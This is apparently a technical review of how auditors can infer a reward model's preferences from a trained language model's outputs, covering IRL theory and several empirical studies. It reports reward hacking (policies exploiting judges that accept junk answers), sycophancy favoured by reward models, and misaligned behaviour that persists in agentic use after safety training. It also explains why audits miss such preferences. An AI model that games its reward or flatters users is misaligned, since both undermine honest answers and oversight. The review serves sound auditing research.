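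shift in log-odds = log(mean of exp(reward / β) with the feature) − log(mean of exp(reward / β) without it)

Both means are over the reference policy's responses to the prompt. The formula follows from a result by Shapira and colleagues (their β is the inverse of the one here). Training multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward / β) / Z, so it multiplies the share of responses with a feature by the average of that factor over those responses. Dividing the share with the feature by the share without it cancels Z.

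Suppose B and C in the worked example contain lists and A doesn't. Lists then rise from 50% of responses to 82%, a log-odds shift of 1.52. The average reward is 1.4 with a list and 0 without one. The shift is slightly larger than the difference between these averages because the exponential gives extra weight to high scores.

That extra weight can even reverse the direction of the change. Suppose half of the reference's answers flatter the user. The other half all score 1, while nine in ten of the flattering answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5, for an average of 0.5. With β at 5, training lowers the share of flattery from 50% to 49%. With β at 1, it raises the share to 85%, because the policy shifts towards the few flattering answers that score 5. Shapira and colleagues prove that the direction follows the average rewards when the optimisation is weak enough, and construct a case where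 stronger optimisation reverses it. An increase in flattery therefore doesn't prove that flattering answers scored higher on average.

Correlated features cause a more ordinary problem, because training can make a penalised feature more common if it often occurs with a rewarded one. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a long answer and subtracts 0.3 for a list, with β at 1. Half of the reference's answers contain lists, and 80% of those are long, compared with 20% of the answers without lists. Training raises the share of answers with lists from 50% to 57%, because lists tend to come with length. An auditor who compared only long answers would correctly infer that the reward penalises lists, since the share of those answers with lists falls from 80% to 75%. But this works only if the auditor thinks of measuring length, and many other features could have the same effect.

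Researchers who can query a reward model avoid this problem with counterfactual pairs. An auditor with token probabilities from both the policy and the reference could run nearly the same test by writing such a pair, calculating each response's log ratio, and subtracting one from the other. In the ideal case, the result is exactly the reward gap divided by β, even if neither model would ever have written either response. Losing this test is the main disadvantage of having samples instead of probabilities.

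### Responses that never occur

Samples also provide little information about rare features. With 1,000 answers from each model, the margin of error on a log-odds shift is about ±0.18 for a feature that appears in half of the answers, but about ±0.88 for one that appears in 1% of them, which is wide enough to hide a reward gap of 0.5β.

An auditor can infer almost nothing about how the reward treats features that neither model produces in the sample. For example, Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces is worth 0.41 points on average. Suppose that a reference policy writes triple spaces in one answer per million and that β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds by exp(4.1), or about 60, but the trained policy still uses triple spaces in only about 60 answers per million. An auditor who reads 1,000 of its answers has a 94% chance of seeing none. The auditor would also see none if the reward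 had penalised triple spaces heavily.

If the reference policy often produced a feature and the finished policy doesn't, the auditor can infer that training removed it.

Exact probabilities would help here in principle. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that if the reference gives every response a nonzero probability, so does the best policy. The auditor could therefore calculate a log ratio for every response. In practice, these ratios are unreliable for very improbable text. When Christian and colleagues subtracted one model's log probabilities from another's, the largest differences could come from junk tokens that neither model would write as an answer, so they multiplied each log ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities. When they fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority, this weighted score recovered those words better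 than any alternative they tried. But the weighting ignores anything rare in both models, so it would also miss triple spaces.

### What the general theorems add

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it. Researchers have known from the start that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and found that the set is large. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is equally good. They proposed choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible, but this heuristic isn't guaranteed to find the true reward.

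Ng and Russell's agent always takes the best action, so an observer learns very little about its reward. Without a drift penalty, the policy in the worked example would always answer C, and an auditor would learn that C had the highest reward but nothing more about A or B. With the penalty, the policy still sometimes answers A or B, at rates that depend on their rewards, which makes the auditor's task easier.

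Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what remains unknown about the reward when the agent has an entropy bonus. For example, with 10 situations and 3 possible actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so the policy provides only two independent numbers per situation, or 20 in total. That leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one per situation. If each prompt is a situation and each whole response is an action, these are the per-prompt constants.

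Watching an agent in a second, sufficiently different environment can determine its reward up to a single constant. This works because the agent's actions lead to new situations, so its choices reveal which situations it values. A chat model that answers one question at a time never chooses its next prompt, so this method can't recover the unknown constant in each prompt's reward.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) cover more kinds of agent and reward in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy, in which the probability of each action rises exponentially with its value, determines the reward except for two kinds of change.

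The timing of a reward can change without affecting the policy, as when the agent gets some of the reward early and loses it again later. A chat model writes token by token, so credit can move from the end of a response to its first word and leave the policy the same. An auditor might learn that one response earned more reward than another, but not which words earned it.

The other ambiguity arises when the reward depends on what happens after the action. If a reward gives 1 point for each thumbs-up and 70% of users click thumbs-up on a certain answer, a reward that always gives 0.7 for that answer would produce the same policy. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards that are indistinguishable in one environment can differ almost without limit when the environment changes. If only 20% of a new group of users clicked thumbs-up on that answer, the click-based reward would average 0.2, while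 the other would stay at 0.7.

With samples instead of the full policy, the reward for anything the agent can never reach is also completely free.

### When nobody knows how the agent uses its reward

These theorems all assume a known rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They have humans in mind, whose choices contain systematic mistakes. They call the rule a planner and prove that any reward can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

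If a chat model flatters its users, at least three explanations are possible. The reward may have favoured flattery and training raised the reward, the reward may have penalised flattery and training somehow lowered the reward, or the reward may have been empty (the same for every output) and training produced flattery regardless. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that reversing both the reward and the planner (here, the training process) leaves the explanation about as simple as before, and that explanations with an empty reward are among the simplest.

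An auditor of a chat model knows more than an observer of humans does. Engineers designed the training algorithm to raise the reward and can check that it does, so the reversed explanation is very unlikely. The auditor knows this from how companies train models and couldn't have learned it from the outputs. The empty-reward explanation is a serious possibility for a chat model, though it sounds absurd for a person, because supervised fine-tuning can also teach flattery.

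Assuming a planner that is only slightly wrong can also mislead. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how far an agent can depart from the assumed rule before the inferred reward becomes faulty. Real training departs from the ideal in messy ways, but best-of-N sampling is a case that is easy to calculate. The system draws several responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. If the system in the worked example drew four, the log ratios would give reward gaps of about 2.2 and 0.9. They would give the same gaps for any rewards that ranked C above B and B above A, because best-of-N uses only the ranking. An auditor who took the gaps for reward differences would be measuring the reference probabilities and the number of draws.

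### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse and colleagues treat an ambiguity as harmless if every reward that fits the evidence gives the same answer to the question being asked. For example, an auditor can determine whether the reward favoured agreeing with a mistaken user without knowing the per-prompt constants, the value of β or how the credit was spread along the response. But an unknown reference policy could reverse the answer, and so could an unmeasured feature that tends to accompany agreement, such as a confident tone. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply the log-ratio formula to sampled responses in *IR³*. They accept on similar grounds that they can't recover the exact reward, because they only need one that explains how the policy changed.

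Predicting what the same reward would do to a different starting model is harder. The auditor doesn't need to know β if the developers keep it the same, because the formula uses only reward divided by β. But the new model may often write things that the old one almost never did. If the new model used triple spaces in 1% of its answers, the factor of 60 that was invisible in the old policy would raise that share to about 38%.

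## Do a policy's habits match its reward model's preferences in real training?

A policy's habits don't reliably match its reward model's preferences. In experiments where researchers had both models, some policies picked up habits that had no effect on the reward model's scores or even lowered them. Some of the reward model's strong preferences barely showed up in the policy's behavior.

### How a feature can spread without earning anything

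Suppose that a share p of the reference policy's answers to a prompt have some feature, such as being long. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that rises with its reward and averages 1 over the reference policy's answers. The feature's share therefore changes by the covariance between having the feature and this factor. (Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together.) If the policy stays close to the reference, the factor is roughly 1 + (reward − average reward) / β, and the rule becomes

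change in share ≈ p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it) / β

Shapira and colleagues derive both the exact rule and this first-order version. Both depend on the answers the reference policy writes, so a feature can grow just because it often appears with something else that earns reward.

For example, suppose a reward gives 1 point for a detailed answer and nothing for length, β is 1, and the reference policy's detailed answers are usually long.

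| Kind of answer | Share in the reference | Reward | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and long | 40% | 1 | 58.5% |
| Detailed and short | 10% | 1 | 14.6% |
| Plain and long | 10% | 0 | 5.4% |
| Plain and short | 40% | 0 | 21.5% |

The share of long answers rises from 50% to 64%, although length itself earns no reward. In the reference policy, long answers averaged 0.8 points and short answers averaged 0.2, so the first-order rule predicts a rise of 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 percentage points, compared with the exact rise of 14.

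An auditor who has measured detail can avoid wrongly concluding that length is rewarded. Before and after training, 80% of detailed answers and 20% of plain answers are long. But that measurement has to be accurate. If the auditor's classifier mislabels one answer in five, the share of long answers rises during training from 68% to 75% among those it marks as detailed, and from 32% to 44% among those it marks as plain, so length again appears to be rewarded.

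Because of the p × (1 − p) factor in the rule, the same reward gap moves a feature found in half of the answers about 25 times as far as one found in 1% of them. An auditor who ranks a reward's preferences by how many percentage points each habit grew will therefore overrate the common ones. Ranking by log-odds shifts largely avoids this problem.

### Sycophancy from one prompt to the next

Shapira and colleagues tested their rule on factual questions where the user pushes a wrong answer, either by suggesting it or by challenging the model's first reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

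They then checked whether this predicted behaviour, using best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers. This involves no training, but raising n selects more strongly for high reward, much as lowering β does, so researchers often use it as a low-compute substitute for reinforcement learning. If no two answers tie, an answer that outscores a fraction u of the policy's answers becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely. With n at 16, the best answers become about 16 times as likely and the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

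As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The researchers had measured the reward gaps on a different model's answers, so the gaps carried over to this policy's answers to some extent. A version of the policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic overall than the SFT version.

A reward model can therefore favour corrections on most prompts and still make a policy more sycophantic overall, if large increases in sycophancy on some prompts outweigh small decreases on the rest. An auditor who saw only the overall increase might report that the reward model favoured agreement, which would be false for most prompts.

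### A habit that four reward models disliked

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built an extreme version of the detail-and-length example. They fine-tuned a Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it gave either an accurate, safe answer that kept mentioning "AI" or an answer that told the user to do something harmful and didn't mention AI.

They then ran best-of-n sampling on this policy with four outside reward models, none of them trained on its answers. In pairs of answers with similar content, these reward models preferred the version with "AI" only 13% to 30% of the time. Yet with all four, the share of selected answers that mentioned AI grew as n increased.

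This happened because Skywork penalized the harmful instructions far more than the keyword, and this policy rarely wrote an answer that avoided both. In the matched pairs, answers averaged 3.2 points with the keyword and 7.7 without it, a penalty of about 4.5 points. Among the policy's own answers, those with the keyword averaged −6.3 and those without it averaged −37.4.

An outsider who compared the outputs before and after selection would conclude that the reward favoured mentions of AI, when all four reward models disfavoured them. Separating good answers from bad ones would barely help, because the policy wrote very few good answers without the keyword to compare with those that had it.

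Hahm and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rank the policy's own answers on quality alone, and trained reward models on those rankings. GPT-4.1 preferred the keyword-free version in 79% of matched pairs, but the resulting reward model preferred the version with the keyword in 77%. Training the policy against this reward model with PPO raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%. The policy's outputs look like those in the previous case, although this reward model favors the keyword and the other four disfavor it.

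The keyword became more common only when it was linked to quality. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share with the keyword from 11% to 33% when answers containing it were only slightly better than the others, but didn't raise it when both kinds were about equally good.

The starting policy also affected the size of the habit. The team trained reward models on the same biased rankings and used them to train two ordinary models, whose better answers were no more likely than their worse ones to mention AI. The keyword's share rose only from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. An auditor who saw 100% in one company's model and 15% in another's could easily conclude that the first company's reward model favored the keyword much more.

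Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between keyword and quality, and nobody knows how often ordinary training produces a link this strong. Zhang and colleagues found a milder mismatch. Their reward model trained without lists or bold text was nearly neutral on lists, but a Llama 3 model trained on its choices still wrote more lists than before. Lists probably tend to accompany something else that the reward model scored highly, though the study didn't test this.

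### Habits that depend on the training method

Zhang and colleagues also used one reward model, biased towards bold text and lists, to train the same starting model in three ways. In offline DPO, the starting model writes all its answers before training, then trains on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. In iterative DPO and PPO, the model keeps writing new answers as it changes, and the reward model scores those too. Both produced stronger formatting habits than offline DPO. The first round of iterative DPO, on 20,000 prompts, produced about as much bias as offline DPO on 60,000. A strong habit may therefore reflect a mild preference that training reinforced many times.

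The training algorithm may strengthen a policy's habits even when the reward reflects no preferences. Some researchers have reported that training on random rewards improves a model's reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses one explanation, that algorithms such as PPO limit how far each update can change a token's probability, in proportion to its current value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This could favour whatever the model already tended to write. Other researchers found no consistent improvement from random rewards, and sometimes a decline.

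A reward can also teach a habit that looks like a preference for something else. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), models trained on maths questions learned to favour option A because the reward was confounded with the answer's position. On one unrelated question, a small Qwen model chose a harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when the same text was option B, which suggests that the model favoured the position rather than the harmful content. This was only one question, but any auditor who can send prompts can run the same swap.

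### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Earlier research mostly studied the effects of optimising a policy too hard against a fixed, flawed reward. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that this can lower true quality, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Developers now often edit the reward to remove a known bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues studied how this affects the policy.

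Researchers trained a small Llama chat model against a Skywork reward model using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that grades each answer relative to others for the same prompt. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA's open-ended questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their pre-training-run levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

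An outsider who saw answers become shorter and more confident might infer that the reward model favoured both, but would probably be wrong about length, because Skywork's reward models tend to score longer answers higher in ordinary data. The rise in confidence is harder to explain. Skywork's models give hedging lower scores, so the reward model may have favoured confidence all along. But the length penalty also discourages hedging, because at 8 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token hedge loses 0.8 points however the reward model scores it. The reward model was the same in every run, so any preference it had for confidence didn't show in the policy's stated confidence until the developers penalised length.

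A length penalty could also encourage a model to side with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight chat models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after accounting for the model and prompt. However, the GRPO runs showed no significant change in sycophancy.

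A correction for length bias can also look successful on average and fail on individual prompts. One published method reduced the average correlation between reward and length, measured across all prompts together, from 0.32 to 0.04. But when answers to the same prompt were compared, which is the only comparison that affects training, four of the five reward models tested ended up favouring shorter answers on that benchmark.

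The researchers prove that a better fixed test set can't solve this problem. Scores on such a set can be identical whether a correction succeeded, moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Their proof keeps the reward, the correction and the test set the same and produces each outcome by changing only the reference policy. A tester can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the policies trained with and without the correction, as long as the measurements include the features that the bias might move to. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported all of this evidence.

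To predict a policy's habits, an auditor therefore needs to know what the policy was like before training, even with full access to the reward model.

### Preferences that leave no trace

Training can reinforce only the outputs a policy produces. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied language models that judge maths answers by comparing them with a correct reference answer. One judge accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems, and a newer one did so on 85%. A policy trained against either judge could earn rewards by writing only "{".

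But the policy almost never wrote such things. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses matched any of 14 known tricks. With 256 responses per training step, that is fewer than 0.03 rewarded tricks per step, even if the judge accepted every one. In the main runs where a policy did take up a trick, it first collected between 234 and 804 rewarded examples. Collecting even 234 at this rate would take more than 7,000 steps, and the runs lasted 300, so an auditor of the finished policy would find no sign of the judge's weakness.

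To study what happens when a policy does try these tricks, Lyu and colleagues planted them in the SFT data. They predicted that the first trick to take over would be the one with the highest exposure, meaning how often the policy produces the trick multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. The prediction was correct in all 12 main runs where a trick took over. The trick that the judge accepted most often took over first in only 6. Takeovers happened only on hard problems, where a trick was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward and so had a larger effect on training.

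In another run, the judge accepted one trick 90% of the time and a second one 61% of the time, but the policy started out producing the second trick several times as often. The second trick spread and the first disappeared from the outputs, so the finished policy showed only the weaker of the judge's two preferences. In three similar runs, the trick that the judge accepted more often began to spread 10, 20 and 130 steps later than the other trick, but had replaced it by the end. Someone auditing an earlier version of those policies would have found the trick that the judge accepted less often.

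A policy can also learn a preference too weakly for it to be noticeable in the outputs. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) studied whether outsiders could detect that a company had trained on private documents. They gave reward models a preference for odd strings, such as a short run of emojis, whenever a document contained a rare marker. The marker raised the reward for the string by about 0.5 points. After reinforcement learning, the marker raised the string's log probability by only 0.08 on one dataset and 0.12 on another. An increase of 0.08 makes the string about 8% more likely, which a reader of ordinary outputs would not notice if the string was already rare.

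Chen and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a lossy channel that passes on 17–23% of the reward model's preference. That percentage is a change in log probability divided by a change in reward points, so it shouldn't be taken as a general rate. In the ideal case, this ratio is 1/β, where β is the strength of the drift penalty, so the measured value depends on that penalty as well as on anything lost in training.

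The detection results are more informative. Although the auditors knew exactly which string and marker to look for and could read token probabilities, they caught only 60–67% of the policies trained on the documents, at a threshold that wrongly flagged up to 10% of the others. The planted examples made up 1% of the training data in this test, and below 0.1% the signal collapsed. An auditor who saw only outputs and didn't know what to look for would do much worse.

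Later training can remove a habit too. In one experiment, Hahm and colleagues repeatedly collected new rankings from the best policy so far, trained a new reward model on all the rankings, and restarted reinforcement learning from the original policy. By the fifth round, the keyword habit grew much more slowly, though answer quality also improved more slowly. An auditor could learn little from that round's policy about how strongly the earlier reward models had favoured the keyword.

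Later training sometimes removes a habit only on the kinds of prompts an auditor is likely to test. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training worked on prompts similar to the training prompts, but misaligned behaviour persisted when the model acted as an agent. An auditor who tested only ordinary chat would have missed that behaviour.

A system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before the user's message, can have a similar effect without any training. If it tells the model to write in plain paragraphs, people using the company's app may never see a trained habit of writing lists. An auditor who can use the model without that prompt, for example through a developer interface, can check whether the habit returns.

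## Has inverse reinforcement learning recovered the reward of a language model?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has approximately recovered the rewards used to train some language models, but only when the researchers had chosen the reward themselves and still had the model from before training. Most of the evidence comes from three studies in which researchers trained a model against a known reward, inferred a reward from text, and compared the two.

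This kind of test can make a method look better than it is. Someone who knows that developers trained a model to avoid toxic language can guess a lot about its reward without reading any outputs. So it matters how much the outputs in each study added to what the researchers already knew.

### Learning to separate toxic text from clean text

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They used a toxicity classifier as the reward, then tried to recover that reward.

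Their method, maximum-margin IRL, looks for a reward that puts the trained model's text as far as possible above the earlier model's text. As they describe it, it goes like this:

1. Take two texts for the same prompt, a non-toxic one from the trained model and a toxic one from the model before RLHF.
2. Run both through a frozen language model and record its internal state for each.
3. Multiply each number in the internal state by a weight and add up the results to get a score.
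4. Adjust the weights to raise the non-toxic text's score above the toxic text's. Pairs in the wrong order count double.

The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the 70M model and 89% for the 410M model.

According to the training details, however, each step used 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500 in Jigsaw, a public dataset of comments already labelled for toxicity. The test sentences came from the same dataset. If that description is right, the main experiment trained an ordinary toxicity classifier on labelled text and made little or no use of the RLHF-trained model's own outputs.

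Two of the results fit this reading. Both recovered rewards matched the toxicity labels better than the original reward did, and the 70M one identified some toxic sentences that the original had missed. A reward inferred from behaviour should mostly repeat the original's mistakes, so the improvement probably came from the labels.

A smaller demonstration did use model outputs. The researchers taught the 70M model to complete sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}", then used RLHF to discourage a list of toxic adjectives. Before RLHF, 500 completions included 151 toxic adjectives, 217 non-toxic ones and 132 that were on neither list. Afterwards, 499 were non-toxic. The recovered reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, but its rank correlation with the true reward (Kendall's tau) was only 0.40. Even here, the researchers picked out the earlier model's toxic completions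 as bad examples, and an auditor who didn't already suspect toxicity wouldn't have known which ones to pick.

In another condition, the demonstrations apparently came from a badly trained model that was about as toxic after RLHF as before. The reward recovered from the 70M version was no better than chance and flagged none of the toxic text. The reward recovered from the 410M version flagged 16–20% of it. This is expected in theory, because a reward that barely changed the policy leaves little evidence of itself in the outputs.

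### Many rewards with the same accuracy

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the recovered reward after each of 60 training passes. Eight of the saved versions for the 70M model classified toxicity about equally well but scored text on different scales. Some gave clean text high positive scores, while others gave toxic text large negative ones.

Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength, because each version might reflect a different human preference and a developer could choose among them. But the 60 versions are stages of one training run on the same labels, so the differences mostly reflect when each version was saved. The printed loss function also doesn't fix the scale, because once most pairs are in the right order, doubling every weight lowers the loss further.

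Accuracy figures don't measure how much a reward's score changes when a text is reworded. The original reward scored a polite notice about deleting a web page 5.21 and a paraphrase of it 5.28. The recovered reward for the 70M model scored them 14.29 and 6.62, and the one for the 410M model 18.28 and 7.75. All three rewards rate both texts as clean, so an accuracy test would count this as perfect agreement. But training a policy on either recovered reward would strongly favor the first wording, while the original reward scores the two almost equally.

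The researchers trained new policies on the recovered rewards. For the 70M model, the share of toxic continuations on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. The recovered reward therefore worked as a training signal, whatever its source. The result for the 410M model is less informative because training on the original reward had barely lowered toxicity, from 23.7% to 22.2%. Training on the recovered reward reduced it to 22.3%.

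### Keeping a range of possible rewards

If many rewards fit the same behaviour, an auditor could report the whole range instead of picking one, as *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) does. The paper also fixes the main problem with the earlier study, because its training pairs are real outputs from the model before and after RLHF.

They again assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's internal state. Before seeing any data, they assume that each weight's possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero. They then update these curves using the Bradley-Terry formula, as if a labeller had preferred each of the trained model's outputs to the earlier model's output for the same prompt. This gives a posterior, the range of weights that remain plausible given the data. They split the data into five rounds, and each later round starts from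 the previous round's posterior.

Most of the tests used models with up to about 1 billion parameters, and a later version added Llama-3.1-8B. The reward was a toxicity classifier, and the outputs were continuations of only about 20 tokens. The recovered reward scored the trained model's output above the earlier model's in 75% of pairs with the 1B Llama model and 77% with the 8B model. With a helpfulness reward instead, the figure was about 73% for both models.

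These percentages are hard to judge without knowing the best possible result. The two models often write similar things, so even the true reward can't always be used to identify which model wrote an output. In the earlier three-answer example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, using the true reward would identify the trained policy's answer only 71% of the time. A score of 75% could be close to the best possible or well below it.

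The recovered reward also separated toxic from clean text well when it scored one text at a time. It ranked a random clean text above a random toxic one 83% of the time for the 1B model and 92% for the 8B model. The equivalent figure for helpfulness was only 70% for both models, although helpfulness is closer than toxicity to what a chat model's reward model measures.

### When a recovered reward goes wrong

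Bou and colleagues got the most useful result by training the original 1B model on the recovered reward, using the posterior's average after each round. With the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing little that made sense. One completion was only "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, the model wrote fluent text and became less toxic at about the same rate as under the true reward.

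Accuracy did not predict this. On the same model, a reward inferred in one round scored the trained model's output higher in 76.0% of pairs, and one inferred over five rounds did so in 75.2%. Both rewards had learned to rank text that the two models write. Training then pushes the policy towards text that neither model writes, and the data do not constrain the scores of such text.

An auditor who has only a closed model's outputs can't run this check, because it requires a copy of the earlier model to retrain and some idea of what the result should look like. Broken text is easy to recognise, but if the recovered reward wrongly favoured a confident tone, for example, the retrained model would write fluently and appear fine.

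### What a narrower posterior does and doesn't show

The researchers measure progress mainly by how much the posterior shrinks. They track the log determinant of its covariance matrix, which falls as the range of plausible weights narrows. It was −196 for the single-round reward and −897 for the five-round reward, a drop they describe as a dramatic reduction in ambiguity.

The drop of 701 is spread over 2,048 weights, one for each number in the 1B Llama model's internal state, so the typical weight's standard deviation shrank by only about 16%.

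A posterior can also shrink while the ambiguity remains. Suppose that length and confidence always increase by the same amount across the outputs in the data. The auditor can then estimate the sum of their weights but not each weight separately, so the correct posterior would keep a wide range for each weight, however many outputs the auditor collected.

Bou and colleagues use a common approximation that gives every weight its own independent bell curve. This can't represent that one weight must be low if the other is high, so it makes both look more certain than they are. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, then by the time there is enough data for the approximation to give 0.1, the correct standard deviation is still about 0.71. With more data, the correct value stays near 0.71 while the approximate one keeps shrinking towards zero. The auditor would end up very sure that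 the reward favoured length and confidence equally, although it might have favoured only one of them.

The posterior also covers only rewards of the assumed form, here a weighted sum that depends on the output and not on the prompt. A reward that favours "Sydney" only when the user has suggested Sydney is therefore excluded. With enough data the posterior would still narrow, but around the wrong reward that best fits the data. The researchers acknowledge that linear rewards are restrictive for complex behaviour, and that a poor choice of features can hide what the reward depends on.

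They also tested whether the posterior could show where it was unreliable, by adding irrelevant keywords to some prompts. The variance of the recovered reward identified the affected outputs with an AUC of 0.86–0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier given only the outputs got 0.55–0.58. The variance is therefore useful for detecting unfamiliar text. But the variance of a weighted sum grows with the text's distance from the average training text almost by definition, so their reported correlation of 0.989 between the two mostly follows from the formula. The variance also can't detect a shortcut that is present throughout the training data, because text containing it resembles the training text.

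### Picking out the trained model's response

IR³, a method Beigi and colleagues published in February 2026, comes closest to the idealised calculation with probabilities, and it needs only samples. For each prompt, the researchers collect one response from the trained policy and four from the reference policy. They then train a neural network to score all five, giving the trained policy's response the highest score.

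This works because the unknown quantities cancel. Under the ideal formula, the trained policy gives each response its reference probability, times a factor that rises exponentially with reward, divided by a constant Z for that prompt. Now take the five responses and suppose that a particular one came from the trained policy. The probability of getting these five in that way is the product of all five reference probabilities, times that response's reward factor, divided by Z. Changing the suspect changes only the reward factor. The reference probabilities and Z are the same whichever response is the odd one out, so they drop out of the comparison:

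chance that response i came from the trained policy = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all five

The three-answer example shows the same thing with numbers. Suppose that one response is A and the other is C, and that one came from each policy. The reference policy writes A 50% of the time and C 20% of the time, while the trained policy writes them 17.9% and 52.9% of the time. The chance that C is the trained policy's answer is

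(0.529 × 0.5) / (0.529 × 0.5 + 0.179 × 0.2) = 0.88

A reward gap of 2 gives the same figure, since e² / (1 + e²) is also 0.88. A network that learns to guess with the right confidence must therefore learn the right gap, even though its training data contains no probabilities. With only two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry, so the argument also justifies the formula in *The Alignment Auditor*.

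The reference probabilities cancel from the formula, but the auditor still needs the reference policy to generate the other four responses. The per-prompt constants and β are also unknown here.

### How close the scores came

Beigi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, using five public reward models in turn as the hidden reward. The Spearman correlation between the network's scores and the true ones, a measure of how well the two rankings agree, was between 0.81 and 0.89. Only the best of the five reached 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as at least 0.89 for all five. On average, the network put about one in seven pairs of responses in the wrong order.

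The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.84 with 10,000 and 0.89 with 50,000, but didn't improve further with 100,000. Making the network larger than about 100 million parameters didn't help either.

These are the best results of the three studies, and the reward models were closer to those used in practice than a toxicity classifier is. But the published results compare each recovered reward only with its own target. Reward models for chat tend to agree that a clear, complete answer beats a bad one, so a network that had learned only this would correlate quite well with all five. Comparing each recovered reward with the other four targets as well would show how much the network had learned about its particular target. If a recovered reward matched another target almost as well as its own, most of the 0.89 would reflect preferences that the reward models share.

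The correlation also depends on whether the researchers ranked responses to the same prompt or to different prompts. A ranking that mixes prompts is affected by the per-prompt constants, which can't be inferred from the outputs. An auditor needs agreement on responses to the same prompt.

### Did the recovered reward produce the same policy?

As a second test, Beigi and colleagues trained a new policy on the recovered reward, starting from the same reference policy and using the same settings. They call the result nearly indistinguishable from the target, the policy trained on the true reward, but their figures support a weaker claim. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the new policy's answer to the target's, and 50% means a tie.

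| Policy | Divergence from target | Average true reward | Win rate against target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Trained to imitate the target's outputs | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Trained with DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Target | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

Training on the recovered reward closed 94% of the gap in true reward and nearly all of the gap in win rate, but only about half of the gap in KL divergence. The new policy was about as good as the target, but it achieved this partly by writing different things. An even win rate doesn't show that two policies write the same things, because a judge may find different answers equally good.

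The remaining difference is probably larger than the figure of 0.024 suggests. If these figures measured the divergence over whole answers, the reference policy's win rate would have to be at least about 35%, by Pinsker's inequality. It was 18%, so the figures are presumably averages per token. If so, a typical 200-token answer from the new policy is about 120 times as likely under that policy as under the target. For the reference policy, the same calculation gives about 9,500. The new policy is a big improvement, but a factor of 120 is large enough that it could still have many habits that the target doesn't have.

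DPO, trained here to prefer the target's outputs to the reference policy's, did slightly better on every measure without a separate reward network. Success at copying a policy's behaviour is therefore fairly weak evidence that a recovered reward is right in its details.

### From a score to a list of preferences

A network that imitates a reward model is as hard to interpret as the reward model, so Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The final score is a weighted sum of the internal state, so it splits into one contribution per feature. An auditor can then see which features raised or lowered the score of each response.

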